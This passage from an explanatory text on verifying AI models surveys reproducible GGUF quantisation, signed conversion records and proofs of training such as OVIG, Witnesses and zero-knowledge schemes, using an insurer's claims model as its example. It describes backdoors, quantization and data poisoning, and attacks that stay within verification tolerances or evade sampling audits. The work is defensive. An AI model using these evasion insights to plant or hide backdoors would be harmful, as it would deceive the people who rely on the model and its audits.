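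Linux can also check a file each time a program reads from it. A feature called fs-verity stores a Merkle tree of the file and does not return a block that no longer matches the tree. The server still has to compare the root of the tree with a trusted value when it opens the file, because an intruder could replace both the file and its tree.

To save time, a system may record that a model passed and skip the next check. If it records the result under the model's address, an attacker can change the file at that address and the system will accept it without checking. Kliukovkin wants KServe to store results by digest instead. That is safer, but the system then has to know the digest of the current copy, so it must either hash the copy again or keep it where nobody else can write.

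Spoczynski and Melara point out another gap, between a check on the main processor and the moment when the GPU uses the weights. An attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection to it, could alter the weights after they passed the check. Hashing the weights on the GPU after the transfer detects changes made on the way. They claim that this eliminates the gap, but the weights can still change in the GPU's memory after the hash, which they themselves list as a threat.

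One of the sample commands repeats the check on a running model every 30 seconds. This would catch a lasting change soon after it happened, but it could miss an attacker who altered the weights and restored them ten seconds later, between two checks.

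## Checking a model that has been quantised

A quantised copy of the claims model fails the department's digest check even if nobody has tampered with it, because quantisation rewrites each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The insurer might want a smaller copy for its branch offices, where the laptops have no large GPU. A model with 7 billion weights would shrink from 14 GB at 16 bits per weight to about 4 GB at four to five bits per weight.

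Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies. A common format is GGUF, which holds the weights, tokenizer and settings in a single file. The open-source program llama.cpp creates and runs these files. The person who converts a model often has no connection to its developer.

### From 16 bits to four

The conversion program splits the weights into small blocks. For each block it stores a scale and, for each weight, a small whole number called a code. To run the model, software multiplies each code by the scale. Four bits allow 16 codes, here −8 to 7. This toy block of four weights shows how the choice of scale affects the codes:

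| Original weight | Code at scale 0.10 | Restored weight | Code at scale 0.09 | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.27 |
| −0.14 | −1 | −0.10 | −2 | −0.18 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 0.60 | 7 | 0.63 |
| −0.42 | −4 | −0.40 | −5 | −0.45 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0021 at the first scale and 0.0038 at the second, so a program that minimises them would choose the first, 0.10. Most popular GGUF formats use this kind of search. The publisher can also supply an importance matrix, which holds statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. The search then counts errors in some weights more heavily than in others.

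The finished file therefore depends on the original weights, the format chosen for each part of the model, the importance matrix, and how the computer rounded its sums during the search.

### Why the converter's signature is not enough

Suppose a contractor converts the claims model for the branch offices and signs the result. The branches can tell that the file came from the contractor. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as an honest one. The model team's signature covers the 16-bit weights and the contractor's covers the 4-bit file, but neither shows that the 4-bit file was made from those weights.

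Quantising the signed original again can show whether the contractor changed anything else. If the same settings produce a file with the same digest, the contractor did the stated conversion and nothing more. Volunteers already check ordinary software this way and, according to Liu and Tsai, can rebuild over 96 per cent of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, byte for byte.

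Converting a model should be easier to repeat than training it, because llama.cpp does the work on the main processor in a fixed way. Liu and Tsai ran 16 combinations of machine, build and format ten times each, and every repeat on the same machine gave identical bytes. Checking a conversion is still difficult because a verifier usually has a different machine and doesn't know how the person who converted the model set up llama.cpp.

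### What publishers of popular files disclose

To find out how often an outsider could repeat a conversion, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads over 30 days, as listed in August 2026. They excluded two that contained no GGUF weights, leaving 198 from 61 publishers. They downloaded only the header of one file from each and looked for four things: the original weights, the conversion program's version, the importance matrix if the publisher had used one, and the build environment. The environment includes the compiler that built llama.cpp from its source code, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings.

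None of the 198 met all four conditions, because no publisher recorded the build environment. The original weights and any importance matrix were available for 148. That count is generous because it accepts weights published in the stated base model's repository. It falls to 111 if the GGUF repository itself must include a full-precision file.

The zero is less surprising given that GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings. According to the specification published by ggml, the project behind the format, a file can name the person who quantised the model and the revision of the quantisation format. The specification also advises recording any deviation from the original weights in the metadata.

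Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, where publishers can write what they like. On 19 cards the publisher named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those cards used the standard templates of two publishers. No card listed a compiler or processor type for the conversion, although one listed some of the build settings.

Even when the record is missing, a verifier can sometimes reproduce a file by guessing the environment, running the conversion and checking whether the digests match. Liu and Tsai reproduced at least three of the 198 files this way, but they didn't try most of the others. Their figure of zero measures only disclosure, and the share of files that could be reproduced by guessing is still unknown.

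### Eight files and two missing settings

They next tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository had a full-precision file, an importance matrix and a model card that listed the llama.cpp release. The eight files were in two formats, Q4_K_M, which uses mostly four bits, and Q8_0, which uses mostly eight. The models were from the Qwen family and had 0.8 to 7 billion parameters.

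Using only what the card disclosed, Liu and Tsai reproduced one file of the eight. Two further settings made most of the difference.

The first is the recipe, the list of formats for the individual tensors. A name such as "Q4_K_M" on a model's card doesn't fully specify this list, because this publisher had kept some tensors of the newer models at higher precision than in the standard mixture. A verifier can read the actual list in the header of the finished file. When Liu and Tsai tried all 23 formats that the publisher offered for the smallest model, they couldn't reproduce any from the format's name alone, but they reproduced all 23 after copying the recipe.

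The second is floating-point contraction, which merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. Take 1.27 × 1.27 + 0.0025 on a machine that keeps three significant digits. If it rounds after each operation, the product 1.6129 becomes 1.61, the sum is 1.6125 and the answer is 1.61. If it rounds only at the end, the sum is 1.6154 and the answer is 1.62. In the search for a scale, a difference like this can change which of two close candidates is chosen, and so change the stored codes, even when nobody has tampered with the model.

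With both settings supplied, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files on x86, the processor type in most servers and PCs, and five on arm64, the type in recent Macs:

| Files | From the card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters, Q4_K_M | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 with 0.8 and 2 billion, Q8_0 | No | Yes | 334 of 335 tensors |
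| Qwen3.5 with 4 billion, Q8_0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, Q8_0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, Q4_K_M | No | No | No |

Digests can differ even when the restored weights are identical, as they did for the two files that nearly matched on arm64. In each file, one tensor contained blocks made up entirely of zeros, and the two processor types stored those zeros as different bytes.

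The complete failure came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts its conversion code to the processor of the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. They had the same problem with a smaller model from that release. Four rebuilds without tampering gave three different results, none matching the published file. A verifier who saw only the mismatch might have accused the publisher of tampering.

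The importance matrix caused a separate problem. Liu and Tsai recalculated it for one model from the text that the publisher linked to. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was only about 0.005 per cent. Converting the model with the recalculated matrix still changed 141 of its 335 tensors, so the publisher has to supply the matrix itself.

These comparisons covered only the tensors, because llama.cpp records the path to the importance matrix on the converter's disk in the file's metadata, and that path differs between machines. A verifier who also compared only the tensors could miss a tampered prompt template, since GGUF stores the template in the metadata too. The branches should compare the template and the tokenizer with the originals separately, and ignore only the path.

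Liu and Tsai also started from the publisher's own 16-bit GGUF file rather than the files that the model's maker released. Somebody could tamper with the model during the conversion to GGUF. They checked that conversion for one repository, and it reproduced exactly.

### Turning off contraction

Anyone compiling llama.cpp can turn contraction off with one setting. Liu and Tsai converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter model to four formats on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. With each machine's default settings, the results matched only for Q8_0, which involves no search for a scale in this setup. With contraction off, they matched for all four formats.

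The setting had almost no effect on quality. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06 per cent. The standard error was 0.005, so the difference may be chance. Liu and Tsai measured this for one model in one format, so somebody should repeat the test before assuming the result holds for larger models.

As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not accepted a proposal to make this setting the default. Relying on each compiler's default is risky because that default can change. According to *Resolve #883*, a software fix for a codec from 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards, Apple's compiler began contracting by default in version 14, which changed the codec's output. The codec's developers fixed the problem with the same setting.

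### What a tolerance lets through

A verifier who cannot match the converter's environment might accept small differences instead of requiring identical bytes. Liu and Tsai measured how much tampering this would allow, again with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Differences that arise without tampering are mostly tiny. Changing only the contraction setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights in the Q4_K_M file, typically by 1.4 per cent of the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor. Changing a stored 4-bit code by one step typically moved a weight by 27 per cent of the standard deviation, about 20 times as far. A test can therefore count the weights that moved by more than, say, 10 per cent of the standard deviation.

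The number of untampered weights that cross that line depends on the two environments. It was 0.018 per cent of the weights for one pair of builds and 0.19 per cent for another. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the converter used has to allow for the worst case. With the limit at 0.19 per cent, the test flagged every tampered model in which at least 0.2 per cent of the weights had changed. It did not flag an untampered published file that Liu and Tsai had kept out of the calibration.

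Below that limit, up to about 2 million altered weights out of 1.1 billion could pass as rounding differences. If the verifier knew the pair of environments, the number fell to about 200,000. Both figures are for one-step changes scattered at random, and they don't measure how much harm such changes would do. They are based on five pairs of environments and one family of models, and a wider range of environments would let more altered weights pass. Statistical tests of this kind can miss targeted edits entirely.

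Exact re-derivation tolerates no differences, because changing a single code changes the digest. This is the main reason to fix the settings rather than allow for differences.

### Checking a random sample

A verifier could save computing time by repeating only part of a conversion. The converter could publish a Merkle root over the blocks of the finished file, and the verifier could pick blocks at random, rebuild each one and compare it with the published version.

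Suppose somebody has altered m of a file's N blocks. A randomly chosen block is untouched with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance that k random checks all miss the tampering is that number multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching it is therefore:

detection = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 10 of 10,000 blocks have been altered, each check has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them, so 3,000 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

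The formula assumes that the verifier may pick the same block twice. Liu and Tsai give the version without repeats, which needs fewer checks:

| Altered blocks in 10,000 | Checks for 95% detection, repeats allowed | Without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 300 | about 290 |
| 10 | about 3,000 | about 2,600 |
| 1 | about 30,000 | 9,500 |

Sampling detects widespread tampering well but often misses a few altered blocks. The verifier has to rebuild nearly the whole file to find a single altered block.

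Real models have far more blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If somebody altered 100 of them, checking about 810,000 blocks would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the change. This is only 3 per cent of the conversion, but the Merkle proofs would take up 0.2 to 0.65 GB. The verifier also has to confirm that the original weights behind each block are genuine. If the maker signed one digest for the whole 14 GB file, the verifier has to download and hash all of it, and might as well then repeat the whole conversion.

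Sampling doesn't remove the need for the right settings either. A verifier with a different contraction setting will find honest blocks that don't match.

### What a conversion record has to bind

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a record of everything that went into the conversion. Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, so that most users could look up a result instead of rebuilding the model themselves. For a private model like the insurer's, the rebuilder would need access to the weights.

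A proposal for such a record already exists. In Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, the quantisation record is one link in a chain of signed records that runs from the training data to each answer the model gives. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF has not adopted it. The right-hand column describes its first version, from March 2026:

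| What the record should fix | Why | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Connects the copy to what the maker signed | Digest and signature |
| Conversion program and release | Code and defaults change between releases | Name, release and digest of the program |
| Compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Rounding can change the stored codes | No field |
| Format of each tensor | One name can stand for different mixtures | Name of the overall method |
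| Importance matrix | A recalculated one gives different weights | No field |
| Tokenizer, prompt template and other metadata | They affect the output even if the weights are intact | Only through the digest of the finished file |
| Finished file | Gives the rebuilder a value to compare | Digest of the file and of each layer |

Liu and Tsai also find that the draft's August revision requires neither the importance matrix nor a usable description of the environment. The digest of the conversion program identifies the program but can't be used to rebuild it. The contractor could supply its own copy, but a dishonest contractor could have built the tampering into it. Building llama.cpp from its public source code with the recorded settings avoids that risk.

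The draft also includes an error limit for each layer. The converter records how much the quantised weights differ from the originals, and recipients should reject a copy whose errors exceed the accepted limit. Anyone with both files can recalculate the errors without knowing the build environment, so this check could work on files that nobody can reproduce exactly. However, Liu and Tsai warn that targeted edits can stay within the limit.

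Sharif lists "quantization poisoning" among the threats that the draft addresses. A model poisoned this way seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. If the original model's maker built in this behaviour, the conversion itself involves no tampering and its record will be correct. Quantising the original again would produce exactly the same harmful copy.

Checking the record also doesn't establish whether the choices in it were suitable. A dishonest contractor could pick an unsuitable recipe or importance matrix, record it truthfully and pass the check. The insurer would need to approve both before the conversion, or test the quantised model.

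Quantisation can make a model useless even when nobody has tampered with it. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 code-capable files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Seven of them each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya rebuilt five suspect files from the original weights, and all five matched the library's copies tensor for tensor, so nobody had corrupted them. For one model, adding an importance matrix raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three levels of quantisation.

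A model's maker can avoid much of the trouble by converting the model itself. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process for converting the company's Granite models, and lists llama.cpp releases known to work with many of them. IBM requires every converted model to run in llama.cpp. Users still have to trust IBM's conversion, but they don't have to trust a third party to do it.

### Fine-tuned models and adapters

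Quantising a fine-tuned model starts from the fine-tuned weights, so the conversion cannot be repeated from the public base model alone. Liu and Tsai's rule accepted the parent's weights as an available source for a fine-tuned model, which is one reason why the count of 148 repositories with available sources is an upper limit. The insurer's record should therefore contain the digest of the claims model itself, with the base model one step further back in the chain.

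The team might instead fine-tune by training an adapter and leaving the base weights alone. In a common type, called LoRA, the change to a matrix of weights W is the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B, multiplied by a fixed number s:

new W = W + s × B × A

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but an adapter of rank 16 for it needs only 131,072 numbers. Merging the adapter into the base model is a fixed calculation, like quantisation, so somebody could in principle repeat the merge and compare digests if the record included both inputs, the value of s, the program and its rounding settings. Liu and Tsai didn't test this.

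If the software keeps the adapter as a separate file (GGUF has a file type for this), an ordinary digest is enough to detect changes to it. The department then needs a single signed record that names both the base model and the adapter, since separate signatures would let an attacker pair a base model from one release with an adapter from another. The record should also show whether the adapter is applied before or after quantisation, because the order generally affects the resulting weights.

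Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) include adapters among the files that automated pipelines fetch from third parties, and note that developers rarely use cryptography to bind statements about training and release to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks those statements before admitting a file to fine-tuning or deployment. For the claims model, such a gate could require a record of each step from the base model to the 4-bit file. Rebuilders could repeat the merge and the conversion, but they would have to run the training again to repeat the fine-tuning.

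## Tampering that a valid record does not reveal

The claims department's model could pass all seven checks and still put letters about flooded houses at the bottom of the pile. The checks compare files with signed statements, so they cannot detect a fault that was already in the files when somebody signed them, or a lie in the statement.

### When every check passes

| What happened | The assumption that failed | Evidence that could expose it |
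|---|---|---|
| A clerk falsified labels before the team hashed the letters | The data was sound when the team signed it | Fresh labels for a random sample; tests of the model's behaviour |
| The training firm signed a false account of its work | The signer told the truth | Re-running part of the training; a mathematical proof of it |
| An intruder took over the observer | The observer's software ran as its makers intended | A second observer; a re-run on other machines |
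| A thief signed with the team's key | Only the team could sign | A log entry that nobody on the team recognises |

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, proposes signed manifests for datasets, software and models. The paper states that once the hashes match, "the system's integrity is assured". The manifests cover labels as well as data, but if someone falsified the labels before the manifest was created, the manifest would still be valid.

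Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding outside audits or AI-based tools that look for poisoned data. Such tools rely on statistics, and Stokes and colleagues point out that they miss some poisoned data and flag some clean data.

The insurer could ask a second clerk to relabel a random sample. If 800 of the 40,000 labels are false, a sample of 150 letters has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. If only 50 are false, the same chance requires a sample of about 2,300. Even a small number of false labels matters, because Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. One wrong label is weak evidence of tampering, since honest clerks make mistakes. But if the dataset's record names the clerk who labelled each letter, repeated errors in one direction by the same clerk would stand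 out.

The outside firm can sign a false record without anyone breaking in. Its signature makes it easier to trace the false record to the firm later, but doesn't reveal that the record is false.

When an independent observer writes the record, the firm's motives don't influence it, but attackers can target the observer instead. On AIBoMGen, someone with an engineer's stolen login could submit a job with their own table and receive a genuine record for it. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave that risk to the company that provides the login service. They suggest stricter container software and monitoring while jobs run to limit escapes from the training container.

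Stokes and colleagues note that a public ledger preserves the order in which people published records. After a key theft, this can help the insurer separate its own records from the thief's. If the insurer knows that the theft happened on 3 March, it can still trust the records that were already on the ledger on 2 March.

Each of these cases except poisoned data leaves a mismatch between the recorded training and the actual weights. Checking the training computation itself can reveal this mismatch.

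### Why two honest runs disagree

GPU rounding usually defeats the obvious check, which is to run the training again and compare digests.

A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 after each addition, so the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

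A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads, and different GPUs split it differently, so rounding can make their results differ in the last digit. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also lists fused operations, scheduling and mixed precision as causes of such differences. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so a difference in the last digit of one number soon spreads to the whole model.

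### Making the machines agree

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh addressed the problem in 2024 by controlling the hardware's non-determinism, so that an auditor could repeat a training run exactly. In one technique, the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a rounding boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. According to Su and colleagues, such methods can add cost or force a firm to train in an unusual way. The auditor also needs enough hardware to repeat the training.

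*Verde* (2025) saves the referee most of that work. Two or more firms run the same job and record digests of their checkpoints. If the final models differ, the referee finds the first checkpoint at which they part. The firms re-run only that stretch, with more checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until a single training step remains in dispute. With N checkpoints at each level, the share of the job that each firm has to re-run is:

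1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + ... = 1 ÷ (N − 1)

With 100 checkpoints this is about 1 per cent. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review of verification costs, states that the scheme needs only one honest firm among those that did the job. But the insurer has to pay at least two firms to do the whole job, so the overhead starts at 100 per cent.

*SEDULity* (2025) has a committee check the training run instead of a second firm. Each member picks a few stages of the run at random, repeats them and compares a hash of the resulting weights with the firm's. A member whose GPU rounds differently would reject an honest run, so this method also requires machines that produce identical results.

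### Re-running segments and allowing for rounding

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues published Proof-of-Learning in 2021. As Su and colleagues describe it, the trainer saves intermediate states and records which examples went into each batch. A verifier repeats some of the updates from the saved states and accepts an update if the distance between its weights and the trainer's is small enough.

Published attacks exploit the allowance for rounding differences. A single distance doesn't show how the change is spread across the weights. If honest rounding moves each of a million weights by 0.001, the usual distance (the square root of the summed squares) is 1. An attacker who moves only 100 weights by 0.1 each produces the same distance, and if those weights are well chosen, this may be enough to change how the model treats certain letters. Longer segments between checkpoints need a larger allowance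 because rounding differences build up, but Su and colleagues produced an attack that passed Proof-of-Learning's checks even with a checkpoint at every step.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses the same idea but needs less storage. The trainer divides the run into segments and, after each pass through the data, publishes a Merkle root over that pass's checkpoints. A random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the next block hash of a blockchain, then determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, so the disk never holds more than one pass's checkpoints plus the selected ones. The verifier measures the final distance relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. This should help late in training, when the weights move little and a fixed allowance would be too loose.

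Random checks are far more likely to catch widespread cheating than a few alterations, as with the blocks of a quantised file. Suppose the insurer's five-hour job has 1,000 segments and a verifier repeats 20 of them at random, which takes about six minutes on the same hardware. If the firm skipped half the segments, it would have about a one in a million chance of going undetected, but if it planted a backdoor in ten segments, it would go undetected about 82 per cent of the time.

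### OVIG and its ten GPUs

Su and colleagues compare gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight, instead of the weights. In their system, OVIG, the customer publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the order of the batches. The firm then trains the model, saves a checkpoint every s steps and posts a Merkle root over the checkpoints. The protocol then draws the intervals to audit. Each member of a committee repeats the training in those intervals, then computes gradients on the same batch from both its own end point and the firm's.

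The members check the spread of differences, from smallest to largest, and an interval fails if any part exceeds its limit. To set the limits, Su and colleagues ran the same steps honestly on ten kinds of NVIDIA and AMD GPU, recorded the largest differences and tripled them.

The largest model Su and colleagues tested was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Training adjusted 25 million of them in the main experiment and about 1 billion in another. None of the attacks succeeded, including dropping part of a batch, training at lower precision, and a targeted attack designed to stay within the limits. The checking added 14.3 per cent to the computation of unverified training, not counting the work of setting the limits. Su and colleagues report that a method that forces exact agreement adds 4.75 times as much, which implies about 68 per cent. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps,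 the evidence took up about a two-thousandth of the space that checkpoints at every step would need.

Su and colleagues found that up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals failed when they reused limits set with a different dataset. At that rate, an audit of 20 intervals could reject an honest firm about one time in five. Setting the limits on the customer's own data avoids the highest false-alarm rates.

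OVIG does not cover changes too small to show up in the gradients, or attacks on the optimiser's saved state (the running averages used to compute each update). It also assumes that most of the committee is honest. For the insurer, privacy may be the bigger obstacle, since the committee needs the letters to repeat the training.

Because OVIG checks only a sample, it also relies on a deposit that the firm loses if an audit fails. Honesty pays when:

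(p − f) × (R + L) > C + (1 − p) × V

Here p is the chance that the audit catches a cheat, f the chance that it wrongly fails an honest firm, R the fee, L the lost deposit, C what cheating saves, and V anything else the cheat is worth to the firm. Suppose the fee is €10,000, skipping work saves €3,000, p is 50 per cent and f is 0.5 per cent. The left side is €4,950 without any deposit, so the threat of losing the fee is enough to deter cheating. But if a competitor would pay the firm €100,000 for a backdoor, the deposit has to exceed €97,000, which few training firms would agree to for a €10,000 job.

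### Recording every update and repeating one in a hundred

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test in 2023 that needs much less computation. A language model briefly overfits to its most recent training data, so a checkpoint should do slightly better on the latest letters than on letters not yet used in training. A verifier with the checkpoints can use this to test whether the firm used the declared data in roughly the declared order. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that the declared letters can still produce the expected result if the firm secretly added others. In their experiments the test often missed added data. Su and colleagues' targeted attack also bypassed a memorisation test of this type in at least one setting.

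Liu and Sharma's own system, Witnesses, avoids the rounding problem by repeating steps on the machine that did the training. For each update it records:

- a hash of the batch
- a hash of the optimiser's state before and after
- a "sketch" of the weights before and after

The program makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the much smaller result. It adds each record to a signed chain, in which the weights after one update must match the weights before the next. It reruns a random 1 per cent of updates with the same compiled program and compares the results.

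Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. Training the largest model on two GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. On the insurer's five-hour job, that would add at most 57 minutes. The verifier reads through the certificate on one processor core without storing it all, and can check whether a particular letter was in the training data.

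In the reported tests, detection was nearly certain for any amount of false data large enough to matter, but the tests spread that data evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. Rerunning a random 1 per cent of updates has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 300 altered ones. If a firm put all its false data into three large batches, only three updates would be altered, and the chance of catching one would fall to 3 per cent.

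The program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's own machine and is protected by obfuscation, which scrambles the code so that the trainer can't extract the keys or imitate the program. The trust "without trusting the trainer" that Liu and Sharma promise in their subtitle therefore depends on the obfuscation holding, which they state as an engineering assumption. That assumption is weak against a firm with time and money, because the firm can study the program for as long as it likes. In their formal security argument, they instead assume a stronger but slower tool, a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof of its own execution.

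### Proving the arithmetic

With a zero-knowledge proof, the insurer doesn't have to repeat any of the training or trust any hardware. The firm commits to the letters and the starting weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then writes each training step as equations between whole numbers and proves that it knows values satisfying them all.

Much of the work is in proving long sums, since each entry in a matrix product is one. A standard method is the sumcheck protocol. Suppose the firm claims that 3 + 5 + 2 + 7 = 17. It reports the totals of the two halves, 8 and 9, and the verifier checks that they add up to 17. The verifier then picks a random number, say 4, and extends the straight line through the two totals to that point:

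8 + 4 × (9 − 8) = 12

The firm combines the two halves in the same way, number by number:

3 + 4 × (2 − 3) = −1

5 + 4 × (7 − 5) = 13

These add up to 12, as they should, and the list is now half as long. A sum of a million terms takes 20 such rounds, after which the verifier checks one value against the commitment. A firm that had claimed 18 would have to keep lying to stay consistent, and the random numbers would almost certainly expose it. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.

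The first practical proofs of training, by Garg and colleagues in 2023, covered only logistic regression. *zkDL* (2023) extended them to deep learning and let a prover combine proofs for different layers and steps. Liang, Guo and colleagues report in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) that Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image model with about 10 million parameters, and that verification takes 0.13 seconds. At that rate, proving a thousand iterations would take about ten days. Liu and Sharma cite a zkDL figure of under a second per update for a model of that size, so reported proving times depend heavily on the design and probably on what each team counted.

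Later systems handle much larger models by proving only adapter training, in which most weights stay fixed. Xia and colleagues list VeriLoRA's proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar system in which a swapped letter, a skipped update or a changed setting makes the proof fail. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but don't give a model size. For data in tables, *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) proves the training of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The insurer could use it for its model that predicts which claims need an inspector.

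Proofs are slow partly because they use numbers of up to 256 bits, instead of the short numbers that GPUs handle well, and have to account for every intermediate value. Proving one adapter step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80 GB GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which avoids disagreements over rounding, but they therefore cover a whole-number version of the training. The insurer has to use the model that this version produces, or accept that the proof does not exactly match the model it uses.

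*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof hides the letters and the weights but reveals the training method, because the verifier needs the method to check the proof. Firms often regard the method as a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished model predicts text, but does not cover how it was trained. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model predicts them. The trainer can't tune the model to the test because it sees the texts only after committing. Liang and colleagues estimate that a complete proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, based on adding up the times for separate operations on synthetic numbers. Committing to a 13-billion-parameter model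 would take roughly another half an hour. A backdoored model can still predict ordinary text well, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the proof as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

### Paying for stronger evidence

| Method | Largest model | Added cost | Verifier's work | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG | 4 billion parameters, some of them fixed | 14.3% more computation | Repeats sampled intervals | Intervals nobody sampled; changes too small for the limits |
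| Witnesses | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Reads a certificate | That the trainer has not broken the obfuscated program |
| Kaizen | 10 million | 882 seconds per iteration | 0.13 seconds | Whether the data was sound |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion, adapter only | About 1,000 times the plain step | Seconds at most, as is usual for such proofs | Whether the data and base model were sound |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus the commitment | Under half a second | How the trainer produced the model |

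AIBoMGen wrote its record in about 0.4 seconds per run, and most event recorders slowed training by less than 2 per cent. OVIG and Witnesses add about as much overhead as training inside protected hardware. If proofs take a thousand times as long as plain training, one GPU would need about seven months to produce them for the insurer's five-hour job. Two hundred GPUs working on different steps could finish in a day or so, but would use the same total GPU time.

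Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that proofs could work even for the largest training runs, where regulators now rely on what companies report. That looks far off when the overhead is a thousandfold for adapters on mid-sized models. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* more cautiously proposes repeating random samples of the work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second option once they mature.

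For work the insurer does itself, an ordinary signed record is probably enough. It is cheap, and the team has little to gain from lying to its employer about which letters it used. But to guard against a disgruntled insider, the insurer would do better to limit who can log in to the training machines than to pay for proofs.

An outside firm has a reason to lie, so the insurer should ask for more than a valid record. Repeating 20 random segments of the training takes minutes and makes large-scale skimping risky. It gives little protection against a carefully placed backdoor, so the insurer would still need to test the model's behaviour.

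An ordinary record can also make a stronger check possible later. If the record includes the order of the batches, the random seed, the software versions and digests of the checkpoints, and the firm keeps the checkpoints themselves, an insurer that has doubts a year later can have someone repeat any segment of the training. Without digests made during training, the firm could prepare new checkpoints that match its account.
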